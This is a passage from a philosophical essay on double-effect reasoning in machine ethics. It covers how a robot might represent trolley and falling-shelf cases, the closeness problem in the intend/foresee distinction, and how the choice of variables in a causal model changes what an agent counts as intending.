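2. *Causal structure.* The reader breaks verbs such as "kill" into a cause and a result, so that "killing the man" becomes doing something that causes him to die. The reader also fills in links that the story omits, for instance that the trolley hits the man.
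3. *Moral structure.* A person's death is a bad effect, and preventing a bad effect is a good one. The five survivals are good and the one death is bad.
4. *Intentional structure.* Without evidence to the contrary, the reader assumes that the bystander aims at the good effect and not the bad one. Turning the trolley lies on the way to saving the five and is a means. The man's death lies on a side branch.
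5. *Deontic structure.* The reader adds legal-sounding labels such as battery (roughly, harmful or offensive contact without consent) and homicide, and places them on the tree. Here both sit on the side branch. In the footbridge case, the battery sits on the path to the goal.

The first two steps start from words. The story's author has already chosen "throw the switch" over "close the fingers and pull", and has used a verb that implies the man's death. A camera supplies no verbs, so a robot would need another way to divide the scene, and physical knowledge to replace what English speakers know about "kill". The later steps work on the output of the earlier ones, so a robot that had the times and causes could in principle apply those later steps unchanged. It would still need to know whether the man consented, and if it assumed good intentions, it would clear Foot's gravediggers unless it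 had evidence against them.

Mikhail criticised the psychologist Joshua Greene's rival theory for not explaining how people interpret a scene in terms of the features the theory relies on. Mikhail's own rules explain more of this process, but they still depend on a person to describe what happened.

### When the agent does nothing

An agent can act without moving. For example, a robot that braces itself under a leaning shelf holds the shelf up while staying still. Davidson stretches "bodily movement" to cover standing fast, so stillness can be an action if the agent intends it under some description. A robot that is still because its battery is flat is not acting.

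*Agents and Their Actions* takes a narrower view, on which refraining from something may be intentional but isn't an action. A robot that deliberately lets the shelf fall on the child would then have performed no action, although people would surely want to judge what it did. Philosophers also dispute whether a failure to act can be a cause. In *Four Friendly Critics*, Moore (2012) responds to the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's criticism of Moore's view that absences cannot be causes. If Moore is right, the robot's failure to act did not cause the child's injury.

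A causal model can work without settling whether failing to act counts as causing the outcome. If Shove is 0, the equations return ChildHit = 1 either way. Omissions are harder to represent in the event calculus, which assumes by default that no unlisted events occur. An encoding of a robot that chose to hold back may therefore look exactly like one whose author forgot about the robot.

To make "did nothing" assessable, the encoding needs at least the act that the agent left undone, the period in which it could have done it, and what would have followed. It also needs what the agent knew and why it held back. One robot may stay still to avoid hurting the man, and foresee that the shelf will hit the child. Another may stay still because it wants the child hit. The child's injury is a side effect for the first robot and an end for the second. Finally, something has to single out this robot,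 since the neighbours didn't catch the shelf either. A duty to look after the child would do it. (What counts as the normal course of events, against which the failure is measured, is a further choice.)

### Counting the actions in the shelf case

The robot shoves and then catches on the clearing reading, and only shoves on the blocking reading. The two sides of the dispute count like this:

| | Clearing | Blocking |
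|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson | Two: the shove, which is also the injuring; and the catch, which is also the protecting of the child | One: the shove, which is also the injuring and the protecting of the child |
| Goldman | At least seven: moving an arm, shoving, clearing the way, injuring; moving the arms again, catching, protecting | At least five: moving an arm, shoving, putting the man under the shelf, injuring, protecting |

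Neither count explains the verdict. If the shelf had a latch that caught it as soon as the man was out of the way, Davidson would count just one action in the clearing reading too, and the injury would still be a side effect. If the robot needed two shoves to get the man under the shelf, the blocking reading would involve two actions, and the man would still be the means. The shelf case supports Bennett's complaint, in *Précis of Events and their Names*, that moral philosophy has suffered from asking about people's actions, as events, when it should have asked about the facts of how they behave.

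The labels on the tree and their positions affect the verdict. The clearing shove lies on the robot's path to the child, so the robot intends it. The doctrine can permit it if it is labelled "shove", a neutral act, but not if Mikhail's fifth step relabels it as battery, because the robot then intends a wrong as its means.

The doctrine's first condition, that the act "taken by itself" is at least neutral, has the same weakness. Pumping is neutral and poisoning is not, but at the pump they may be one event. A program that looks for a rule against Pump will find none and permit the act, unless the encoding also links Pump to Poison.

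The count can still affect a program's result by accident. HERA adds up the values of every action and consequence in its model. Suppose the child's safety is worth +10 and the man's injury −4, for a total of +6. If a programmer lists "the man is hurt", "his wrist is broken" and "he has a fracture" as three consequences, each at −4, the total falls to −2 and the program forbids the shove because the same injury is counted three times.

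## How an intended effect is described: the closeness problem

The agent on the footbridge needs the heavy man's body on the track but doesn't need him dead. The agent could therefore claim to have intended only to stop the trolley with the man's body, and to have foreseen his death as a side effect. If that claim is acceptable, the doctrine of double effect no longer supports one of its best-known verdicts, that pushing the man is wrong. The natural reply is that being hit by a trolley and being killed by it are too close together for anyone to intend one without the other. Philosophers have tried for more than fifty years to say what "too close" means, and they call this difficulty the closeness problem.

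### The argument and its cases

The objection runs as follows:

1. An agent intends only the end of a plan and whatever the plan needs as a means.
2. When someone seems to use a harm as a means, the plan nearly always needs something narrower than the harm.
3. So the agent doesn't intend the harm.
4. The doctrine's stricter rule applies only to intended harms, so it forbids almost nothing.

The first premise fits ordinary planning. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of someone who drives to buy food. The driver expects the trip to wear down the tyres but didn't choose to drive for that purpose, so the driver foresees the wear without intending it.

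The second premise rests on a handful of cases. In Foot's case, a party of cave explorers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while flood water rises behind him. His head is outside, so he will survive if they wait, but the others will drown unless they blast him out with their stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces" and merely foresaw his death. She thought it would be ridiculous for the doctrine of double effect to accept this argument, but that the doctrine's defenders would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

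Another case is craniotomy, a practically obsolete operation in which a doctor crushes the skull of a fetus stuck in the birth canal because the woman will otherwise die. Catholic moralists traditionally forbade it but allowed a doctor to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus dies in both cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the doctor's means in a craniotomy is strictly the crushing of the skull, not the death. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, a Polish survey of the debate, credits Foot with posing the closeness problem when she cited and rejected Hart's reading.

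The third case comes from Bennett. A terror bomber attacks civilians to demoralise the enemy, while a strategic bomber attacks a factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine is supposed to condemn the first and sometimes permit the second. But the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so the plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards.

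If all these agents are right about their intentions, the doctrine prohibits only the plans of people who want harm for its own sake or, as the philosopher Alison McIntyre warned, of "sadists, torturers and psychopaths".

Defenders of double effect can't reject narrow descriptions outright, because they rely on them too. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas accept that this person may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that the flames will kill him. The explorers describe their use of dynamite in much the same way, so anyone who accepts the first description but rejects the second has to explain the difference.

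### Killing people to make them look dead

An easy first answer to Bennett's bomber example is that the bomber has to make the civilians look dead somehow, and does it by killing them. The deaths are a step in the chain between dropping the bombs and creating the appearance. FitzPatrick (2006) makes this point in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, gives the same answer and adds that the bomber chose killing over other methods, such as holograms.

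FitzPatrick argues that the bomber chose killing as the way to get the result. It doesn't help the bomber to say that a miracle in which the bombs only knocked everyone out would have been just as welcome. That shows only that the deaths were not the bomber's end, and the bomber had no knock-out bombs and no control over miracles.

However, the answer works only when the harm itself produces the next step, and the explorers don't blow the man to pieces by killing him. The terror bomber can also make the narrower claim that the means was to strike the civilians hard enough to make them look dead.

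Other philosophers built cases in which the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. In one attributed to David Lewis, enemy leaders watch from far away and surrender when they see bombs explode over a city, an instant before anyone below dies. In Mark Johnston's version, the leaders sit in a fortress and are persuaded by explosions they know about only from screens, which show nothing except whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. Most people would still call both cases terror bombing.

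### Four facts that might make two effects close

Foot suggested, on the doctrine's behalf, that anything very close to what the agent literally aims at should count as part of the aim, but she offered no criterion of closeness. A criterion could be based on at least four kinds of fact, which give different results.

The simplest test of closeness is causal certainty, which holds that an agent who intends one thing also intends whatever that thing is certain to cause. But a bystander who turns the trolley may be certain that the man on the side track will die, as may a surgeon who removes a cancerous womb that the fetus will die. The test would count both deaths as intended, which would remove the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects that it was meant to preserve.

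Logical necessity is a much stricter test, which counts a further effect as intended only if the first could not possibly occur without it. Bennett found that this test proves very little. A doctor who intends to crush a skull must intend to change its shape, but a crushed skull doesn't logically entail a death, since God could restore it. The test also includes too much. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, notes that "2 + 2 = 4" follows logically from every report of anything he has done, though he has never brought it about.

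Constitution is the relation between a thing and what makes it up, and it differs from causation. FitzPatrick's example is a university rule that a student with an "F" in any class cannot receive financial aid. Under this rule, being ineligible consists in having an "F" and is not an effect of it. The connection is not logically necessary, because the university could have had a different rule.

The agent's own conception may differ from all of these. Pruss describes a rich eccentric who will give billions to famine relief if you enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You know that she is human and shoot her anyway. The death of the mammal and the death of the human are the same death, but only her being a mammal matters to your plan.

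Bennett ended with a looser test that falls between logical necessity and causal certainty. Two effects are tightly bound if an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to produce one without the other. People can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the factory's neighbours, or a technology for bringing a fetus to term outside the womb, but not a way to crush a baby's head and leave the baby alive. Delaney objects that the test gives no clear guidance about a weapons store under a school. Chyrowicz adds that one ordinary person may understand what another finds inconceivable.

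### FitzPatrick's answer: constitution

On FitzPatrick's account, an agent who intends one state of affairs also intends a second if the first constitutes the second, the agent knows this, and the connection is natural rather than conventional. The explosion causes both the man's being blown to bits and his being killed, but his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed rather than causing it. FitzPatrick compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which nobody can do without aiming at the target.

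The trolley's change of track, by contrast, causes the death on the side track but does not constitute it. FitzPatrick has to distinguish states of affairs from acts. If turning the trolley and killing the man are one act under two descriptions, as Anscombe and Davidson held, a test based on the identity of acts would condemn the bystander at the switch along with the explorers. Even then, the trolley's change of track and the man's death are different states of affairs.

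The restriction to natural connections handles the case of the "F" grade. A teacher who dislikes the financial aid rule can plausibly intend the grade without intending the loss of aid, because the university made the rule and enforces it. The explorers, by contrast, cannot attribute the link between exploding and dying to anyone else.

Suppose a pilot destroys a whole area where civilians live to kill one militant. On FitzPatrick's account, obliterating the area constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it. The pilot therefore can't claim to have merely foreseen the civilian deaths, even though they don't further the pilot's aim. FitzPatrick still distinguishes this from terror bombing, in which the bomber seeks civilian deaths.

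Timing also affects whether an injury constitutes a death. A woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death a day later because no medical help is available. His being cut leads to his death but doesn't constitute it. This distinction keeps one of Aquinas's verdicts on self-defence, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on how soon the victim dies.

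The hardest objection is that people can redescribe what an act causes as part of the act. Chyrowicz accepts that a fetus's death is not part of a hysterectomy in general. But when a surgeon removes the womb of a woman whose fetus cannot yet live outside it, she argues, the death becomes constitutive of that particular operation. FitzPatrick would presumably answer that the removal still only causes the death. To show that, he would need a way to tell causing from constituting that doesn't assume the verdicts he wants, and his examples do more to provide one than his definition does.

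### Delaney's answer: the ordinary concept of intention

Delaney doubts that any precise relation can capture closeness. He relies instead on "felt closeness", the ordinary sense that some effects are too tightly bound to separate. He thinks that in Johnston's case, a rational person can't intend to detonate a nuclear weapon over civilians without intending to kill them. In his view, competent users of the concept of intention just judge that this is so, and no further fact about logic or causation settles it.

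Delaney describes two ways in which this might work. The bomber may have one complex intention, to detonate the weapon and kill the civilians, or two inseparable intentions. Delaney finds both uncomfortable. The first makes the deaths part of the means although they are useless, and the second makes them an end although nobody wants them. He prefers the second because intending something without desiring it makes more sense to him than a means that achieves nothing.

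Delaney applies the idea to cases of targeting. Suppose a pilot can find a hidden weapons store only by aiming at the people whose movements guide the bombs. Similarly, fishermen cast nets over dolphins, which are easy to see, to catch the tuna swimming beneath them. Delaney thinks the pilot intends to kill the people and the fishermen intend to catch the dolphins, but admits that reasonable philosophers could disagree.

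Delaney also says the main danger in his approach is "backsolving", where a philosopher decides which acts are wrong and then sorts their effects into intended and foreseen so that the doctrine agrees. He hopes that the ordinary concept of intention is independent enough of moral judgment to prevent this. Knobe's findings make that doubtful, since people are readier to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. If disapproval makes an effect feel closer to what was intended, that closeness can't also be the reason for the disapproval. Delaney's support for closeness is qualified because nobody has managed to replace it with a precise standard.

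### Treating the narrower effect as harm enough

Another group of answers accepts the explorers' narrow description but objects to what it describes. They hold that blowing someone to pieces is a serious enough harm even if the description doesn't mention death. T. A. Cavanaugh argued in 2006 that the doctor who performs a craniotomy intends to crush the skull, which is a grave injury, and that intending a grave injury to an innocent being is already impermissible. Stuchlik (2017), in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*, replied to critics of this kind of view. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of his book on double effect, describes how hard it has been to specify a criterion of closeness. His own rule forbids intending something that is in fact a serious harm to an innocent person, whether or not the agent intends it as a harm.

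In *The Relevance Thesis and the Trap of Mistakenly Strict Principles about Abortion*, Masek objects to this rule with the case of surgeons who take a kidney from a living donor. They intend to cut open the donor's abdomen and remove an organ for someone else's benefit. If a crushed skull is itself a harm, a lost kidney seems to be one too, even with the donor's consent. Masek argues that a crushed skull only causes harm, namely death or the loss of some function, whereas an octopus could survive having its head squashed.

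Under Ralph Wedgwood's test, an intended state of affairs is bad if a person of good character who heard that it had occurred would, other things being equal, take this as bad news. "A trolley has hit a man" is bad news, but "a trolley has changed track" isn't. Critics reply that the result depends on how much the report includes, since the change of track is also bad news if the report mentions the workman on the side track.

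These answers work better for the cave and footbridge cases than for Lewis's and Johnston's bombers. Those bombers need only an explosion above a city, and an explosion is not in itself an injury to anyone.

### Masek's answer: accept the narrow verdicts

Masek accepts the argument as far as its third step. He holds that a person intends something only if it explains the person's action. As evidence of intention, he asks whether the agent would still reach the goal if the effect did not occur but everything else stayed the same. If a doctor crushed a fetus's skull and the fetus somehow survived, the woman would still be safe. So the doctor doesn't intend the death, and Masek accepts doctors saving women this way. But a woman who ends her pregnancy with a drug that she knows works by killing the fetus does intend the death, because the fetus's survival would defeat her purpose.

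FitzPatrick rejects this use of "what if" questions for the same reason he rejected the bomber's miracle. The answers show that the agent doesn't want the death for its own sake, but not whether the death is part of the means the agent actually chose. This is the main disagreement between them.

Masek's argument is strongest against the view that anyone who intends one thing, and knows that it is identical to another, intends the other too. In one example, a man with a severe stutter testifies in court for his father. He knows that he will stutter on every syllable, and squeezes a stress ball to reduce it. On this view, he intends to stutter because he intends to testify, yet he also intends to avoid stuttering. Masek also adds a filter to Anscombe's water pump. If someone else switches the filter on and off, the water is alternately poisoned and clean, and this view implies that the intention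 of the man at the pump keeps changing even though he just keeps pumping.

Masek treats the zoo case as underdescribed. If the gunman sees that the zookeeper is human, reasons that killing a human counts as killing a mammal, and decides to shoot for that reason, he intends to kill a human. If he decides to shoot a large shape in the dark and only then sees that it is a woman, he doesn't intend to kill a human. He is guilty of murder either way, because murder doesn't require the killer to care whether the victim is human. Masek says he has no more intuition about what someone intends than about whether 7,039 is prime, and he suspects that most people's intuitions about intention are really about guilt.

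Moschella (2023) defends a similarly narrow account in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An agent adopts a proposal for action, which contains the end and the means the agent thinks necessary. Everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain and causally inseparable from the means. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade proposes to absorb the blast with his body, so he doesn't intend to die.

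Under this approach, the doctrine no longer explains the contrasts that made it attractive. Chyrowicz remarks that Masek eliminates the closeness problem rather than solving it, since the opposition between craniotomy and hysterectomy no longer makes sense. Masek can condemn the explorers or Johnston's bomber only by another rule, such as one against killing unjustly, whatever the killer intends. Moschella's theory contains other rules, including one of fairness. But if those rules decide the hard cases, it is less clear what the ban on intended harm adds.

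Hills tried to soften the narrow view. She agreed that an agent's plan could leave out the death, but argued that few real people have such plans. The best way to make civilians look dead is to kill them. And the explorers, if they are decent, would rather their friend died at once than survived in agony, so they probably intend to kill him. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, whose 2015 review of the debate is one of Chyrowicz's sources, found a paradox in this argument. If the same reasoning applies to craniotomy, a kinder doctor has more reason to make sure that the fetus dies, and so is more likely to have the forbidden intention.

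### Quinn's answer: intended involvement

Warren Quinn tried in 1989 to avoid the question. He thought it enough to ask whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something, even if the agent doesn't intend to harm them. In *direct* agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes their harm. In *indirect* agency, the agent either doesn't intend to involve them in this way or intends an involvement that doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn's version of the doctrine makes harm through direct agency harder to justify than harm through indirect agency, but doesn't absolutely forbid it.

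This sorts the standard cases quickly. The explorers intend to involve the fat man in an explosion, and it kills him. The terror bomber needs the civilians under the bombs, even if only to make them look dead. The strategic bomber would be just as happy if nobody lived near the factory. Quinn could even include Lewis's bomber, who strictly intends to make bombs explode over people. The classification depends on what part the victims play in the plan and whether the harm results from that part.

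Quinn cared about this for a broadly Kantian reason. Someone who harms by direct agency treats the victims "as if they were then and there for his purposes".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one drawback of Quinn's distinction. The soldier who throws himself on the grenade directly involves himself in the blast, so the distinction no longer explains why his sacrifice differs from suicide. The same goes for killing in self-defence with overwhelming force. If these acts are permissible, something else must explain why.

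### Fischer, Ravizza and Copp against Quinn

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) make the most detailed attack on Quinn in *Quinn on Double Effect*. They argue that his distinction sorts cases wrongly, that it leads to implausible moral conclusions, and that his Kantian reason doesn't support it. Like Quinn, they consider only harms that violate someone's rights. Without that limit, a commander who sends soldiers into battle in a just war would count as harming them by direct agency.

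In their first example, Jack wants Sam to leave the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. He tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives there, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something, Sam's absence served Jack's purpose, and Sam was harmed as a result. This is direct agency by Quinn's definition, although Jack was hardly aiming at evil.

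Quinn might reply that the harm has to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that was useful. This excludes Jack's case, because Jack needed Sam out of the library, and the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam. But it also excludes Bennett's bomber. The bomber needed the civilians to look dead, and the harm came from something incidental, namely that he made them look dead by killing them. Quinn's account covers Jack if the connection between involvement and harm can be loose, and excludes the bomber if it must be tight, so Quinn has to say how close the connection must be, which is the question he wanted to avoid.

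The definition also classes agency as indirect in some cases where people do aim at evil. Suppose a terror bomber aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. The bomber's agency is indirect because what the bomber intended for the schoolchildren never happened, so it harmed nobody. Bill's agency is also indirect when he drives to the coffeehouse to run over Sam, whom he hates, but Sam is distracted by Bill's flashy car, swerves in front of a truck and dies.

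An obvious repair is to consider only harms that the agent foresees, and Fischer and colleagues revise their cases to fit this restriction. Jack now knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and that Sam will be killed. His agency is still direct, though his motives have the same structure as the strategic bomber's, since he wants Sam elsewhere and Sam's death does not serve his purpose. Bill now expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam and goes along to kill him if they fail. Sam sees the car and swerves onto a railway line, where a train hits him. Bill's agency is still indirect. Both classifications are the opposite of what the doctrine's defenders would want.

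To make their moral objection, they describe three ways of saving valuable books from a bomb in a library. In each, the agents know that Mary will very probably die, but she and the books survive.

| Case | What the agents do | What happens | Quinn's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb Remover 1 | Ask Mary to fetch the box that contains the bomb | She carries it away from the books and it kills her | Direct |
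| Bomb Remover 2 | Ask Mary to put the books in a steel case | She forgets, carries the bomb away instead, and it kills her | Indirect |
| Bomb Remover 3 | Carry the bomb to the table where Mary is working | It kills her there | Indirect |

Quinn would have to say that the first case is harder to justify than the other two. Fischer and colleagues find all three equally hard to justify. It would be especially strange if Mary's forgetfulness in the second case improved the agents' conduct.

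They make a similar point with a variation on Lewis's bomber. Suppose that an optical illusion convinces the enemy leaders before the bombs explode, and that the aircraft produces it during an approach that can't be stopped once begun. The bomber no longer needs to involve the civilians in anything, so the agency becomes indirect, but killing them seems no better than before.

Finally, they consider Quinn's Kantian reason. They argue that if it is wrong to harm people without their consent by making use of them, it is surely also wrong to do them equal harm without their consent by doing something else that is useful. The strategic bomber's victims didn't consent either. In Bomb Remover 3, nobody uses Mary, but the agents still show her no respect.

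The missed school and Mary's mistake are less damaging objections because they matter only if we judge acts by what happened. Quinn could apply his distinction to the plan before anyone carries it out, and then both cases would count as direct. Fischer and colleagues answer that his definition refers to what actually contributes to the harm, and that people also use the doctrine to judge past acts. They read Quinn's definition correctly, but it could be reworded.

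The first and third bomb cases are also harder to compare than they look, because saving books doesn't justify a death, so all three acts are plainly wrong. If the bomb threatened five people instead, and there was no time to warn Mary, the third case would resemble turning the trolley, which many people accept. Sending Mary to carry the bomb without telling her what it is would still seem worse to many of them. The dilemma about Jack and Bennett's bomber is the more serious problem because it doesn't depend on luck or on the value of books.

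### Pruss's answer: what the agent accomplishes

Pruss agrees with Masek that the zoo gunman may not intend to kill a human. He concludes that the doctrine should be about what an agent *accomplishes* rather than intends, meaning whatever actually fulfils the agent's plan. Anything identical to an accomplishment is also an accomplishment, however the agent describes it. Suppose Marcus kills Cicero to spare Tully a rival, not knowing that Cicero is Tully. Marcus accomplished Tully's death, although he intended to help him. The gunman likewise accomplished a human's death, because the mammal's death was a human's death.

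The revised principle is that an action is intrinsically wrong because of a basic evil, such as a death, if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. Plans that fail need a further rule, which is that it is wrong to try to do wrong. The fact that settles closeness is then the identity of events, and the agent's way of thinking about them matters much less. (It still affects blame. Someone who gasses a noisy "rat" next door and kills a neighbour has done wrong, but may not be guilty of murder.)

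Bennett had argued that tests of this kind must fail. If we divide events finely, the terror bomber can always find a harmless one to intend. If we divide them coarsely, the strategic bomber's explosion is the same event as the killing of the civilians. Pruss divides events coarsely but replies that the explosion is the cause of the deaths, and a cause is never identical to its effect, so the strategic bomber accomplishes the explosion but not the deaths.

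Unfortunately, this reply also applies to the agent on the footbridge. The agent accomplishes the absorption of the trolley's energy by the man's body. That absorption causes his death and is therefore distinct from it, so the principle doesn't condemn the push. Pruss admits this and adds a rule that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who hasn't consented. Absorbing a trolley's energy is a grave danger in itself, while a trolley's taking a certain path is dangerous only if someone is on it.

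That may be the right distinction, but it means that Pruss's version of double effect handles the zookeeper case while the footbridge case needs a separate rule about danger. That rule also has to distinguish what is dangerous in itself from what is dangerous because of its surroundings, which is close to FitzPatrick's distinction between constituting a harm and causing one. Pruss leaves open how to count accomplishments in general.

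### Recent views of the problem itself

David Černý argued in 2020 that the closeness problem isn't a real problem. He claims that a craniotomy is already a forbidden mutilation under the doctrine's first condition, so the question of means never arises. He also thinks that a doctor who knows anatomy can't rationally crush a fetus's skull and deny intending its death. Chyrowicz isn't persuaded that craniotomy differs so sharply from hysterectomy, because no further cause comes between removing the womb and the fetus's death.

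She thinks philosophers have been looking for one rule to cover cases with different structures. Each proposal settles some cases and fails on others. She suggests that it may be better to examine at least some cases individually, as Aquinas did. He discussed only self-defence, and he didn't rely on the defender's own account of his intention. A defender who knowingly used more force than he needed showed that he was aiming at the attacker's death.

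Other people can at least check the amount of force. But it doesn't distinguish the explorers from the man with the flame-thrower, because both use the least force that will work. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, argues that critics have conflated several objections under one name. It concludes that the strongest objection may be a dilemma that combines two of them, and that nobody has yet solved it.

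## How the choice of variables changes what is intended

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent on the footbridge intends the heavy man's death or only the collision. A programmer who writes a causal model of the scene answers that question by deciding whether the collision and the death are one variable or two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner showed this with a definition of intention that a program can apply.

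### The definition

People act to change certain things, and they would have no reason to act if those things would turn out the same anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build on this idea. They assume that the agent assigns a utility to every complete outcome and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The agent intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to a minimal set such that some other act would be at least as good if the variables in the set were fixed at the values the chosen act would give them.

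Let U(a) be the utility of doing *a*. Let U(a′, X ← Xa) be the utility of doing *a′* instead while the variables in X keep the values that *a* would have given them. REF(a), the *reference set*, contains the alternatives that count for the comparison. Leaving out uncertainty, an agent who does *a* intends to affect every variable in a set X if:

```
(1)  U(a)  ≤  U(a′, X ← Xa)    for at least one a′ in REF(a)
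(2)  U(a)  >  U(a′, Y ← Ya)    for every a′ in REF(a)
                               and every smaller set Y within X
```

The definition uses sets because an agent may have two aims, either of which would be reason enough to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths. Condition (2) excludes variables that make no difference, such as the death of a waiter whom Louis has nothing against.

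A further step identifies the intended outcome for a variable. Of the values the act might give the variable, the agent intends the one with the highest expected utility. A surgeon who operates on a lung cancer intends the cure, even if the patient dies. If the act can have only one result, the agent intends that result.

### The loop case in numbers

In Thomson's loop case, the trolley will kill the five unless the bystander pulls a lever that sends it round the loop, where a man's body will stop it. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, TH be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and TS be 1 if the trolley stops in time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare two models:

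```
Separate variables        Merged variables
TH = A                    D  = A
D  = TH                   TS = D
TS = TH
```

If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1 in both models. The table gives the utility of leaving the lever alone when one variable is fixed at the value that pulling would have given it.

| Fixed variable | Separate variables | Merged variables |
|---|---|---|
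| None | −5 (the five die) | −5 (the five die) |
| TH = 1 | −1 (only the man dies) | No such variable |
| D = 1 | −6 (all six die) | −1 (only the man dies) |
| TS = 1 | 0 (nobody dies) | 0 (nobody dies) |

The bystander intends to affect a variable if fixing it brings the utility up to at least −1. With separate variables, the bystander intends the hit and the stop but not the death. Adding D to a larger set doesn't make the death intended, because any set that reaches −1 already contains TH or TS, and either is enough by itself. With merged variables, the bystander intends the death.

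The same models apply to the footbridge if A stands for pushing the man. Every equation and number stays the same, so the agent intends the hit but not the death in one model, and intends the death in the other.

At the plain switch, fixing the workman's death while leaving the switch alone also gives −6. With separate variables, the death therefore has the same status in all three cases, and the loop and the footbridge differ from the plain switch because the agent intends the hit. A double-effect program will distinguish them on this basis only if someone has given the hit a negative value of its own. The same problem arises in the blocking reading of the shelf case, which has separate variables for the man being struck and being injured. The robot intends the shelf to strike him but not to injure him, so a program that lists only the injury as bad would find no bad intention and no bad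 means.

### Imagining the hit without the death

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". They suggest that the merged model is appropriate if the person cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This is close to Bennett's test of what an ordinary person would find inconceivable, but it depends on what that particular person can imagine.

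The merged model has a fault that this person would overlook. Its verdict depends on setting D to 1 while the lever stays where it is. Suppose the man on the loop died of a heart attack as the trolley ran straight on. The model predicts that the trolley would stop, but it would kill the five. If D means only that the man dies, the correct equation is TS = A, and setting D to 1 gives −6 again. The model's prediction is right only if D means that the trolley both hits and kills the man. In that case the bystander intends the death because the programmer included it in the definition of a variable that the bystander needs to equal 1.

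A programmer could do the same at the plain switch. If a bystander cannot imagine the trolley taking the side track without killing the workman, a single variable, K, could stand for both events. The five are safe if K is 1, so fixing K while leaving the switch alone gives −1, and this bystander intends the workman's death. But this bystander has the same plan as any other bystander who throws the switch.

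Anyone can imagine the workman jumping clear, but most people can also imagine a man surviving a collision with a trolley. In that case, the separate model applies and the agent on the footbridge doesn't intend the man's death. The suggestion therefore gives double effect its usual verdicts only for people who can imagine the workman escaping but can't imagine the man on the footbridge surviving. It also implies that a paramedic who has treated survivors of such accidents would intend less by the push than a novice would.

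A robot can imagine only what its variables can represent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a later definition of the same general kind, in which intention also depends on the agent's own causal model. A robot's model comes from a designer or from a method that learns variables from data, so appealing to what the robot can imagine does not avoid the choice of variables.

Splitting variables doesn't always reduce what an agent intends. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which will lead to a job worth 10, for a total of 19. Fixing the grades also secures the job and gives 20 without studying, so she intends the grades. Fixing only the job gives 10, so she doesn't intend the job, which seems wrong. Suppose we add a variable for her sense of accomplishment and move the grades' 10 points to it. Fixing either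 the accomplishment or the job alone gives 10, but fixing both gives 20, so she intends both.

### Rules for choosing variables

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) give advice on choosing variables for judging whether one event caused another. Much of it applies to intention too. They hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly predict the effects of interventions.

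A model needs enough variables to tell rival explanations apart. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, a model that records only the throws and the breakage can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, so it also needs variables for whose rock hit. A model of the shelf case similarly needs a variable for where the man ends up.

Each variable also needs enough values to distinguish cases that have different effects. Suppose a stuck door opens only if someone gives it a solid push, but any push sets off an alarm. A variable that is 1 for a solid push and 0 otherwise can predict whether the door opens but not whether the alarm goes off, because 0 covers both a light push and no push. The merged trolley variable has the same defect, because its 0 covers both the case where the trolley misses the man and the five die, and the case where he survives being hit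 and the five live. By this standard the separate model is better, and in that model the agent on the footbridge doesn't intend the death.

Variables shouldn't be logically related. If one variable records that Martha says "hello" and another that she says it loudly, the model allows an impossible intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it. This rule excludes a model with both "the trolley hits the man" and "the trolley hits and kills the man". But a programmer could still split the hit into two variables, one for the man's body slowing the trolley and one for the trolley crushing his body. Fixing the first variable would be enough to save the five, so the agent would no longer count as intending the crushing.

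Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that there is strong reason to accept a verdict if it stops changing as the model gains variables. They suspected that new variables matter only when they change the pattern of causal paths, as TH does when it turns a chain from death to stopping into a fork, but they had no general theorem. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) proves that a verdict may never stop changing. It constructs an endless sequence of models, each extending the one before, in which an event alternates between being a cause and not being one.

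Halpern and Hitchcock think the dispute over whether a push and a hard push are one event or two is a pseudoproblem. They would rather ask which model predicts the effects of interventions without misleading anyone. They don't expect their rules to single out one model, and they say far more work is needed before people use causal models in applications.

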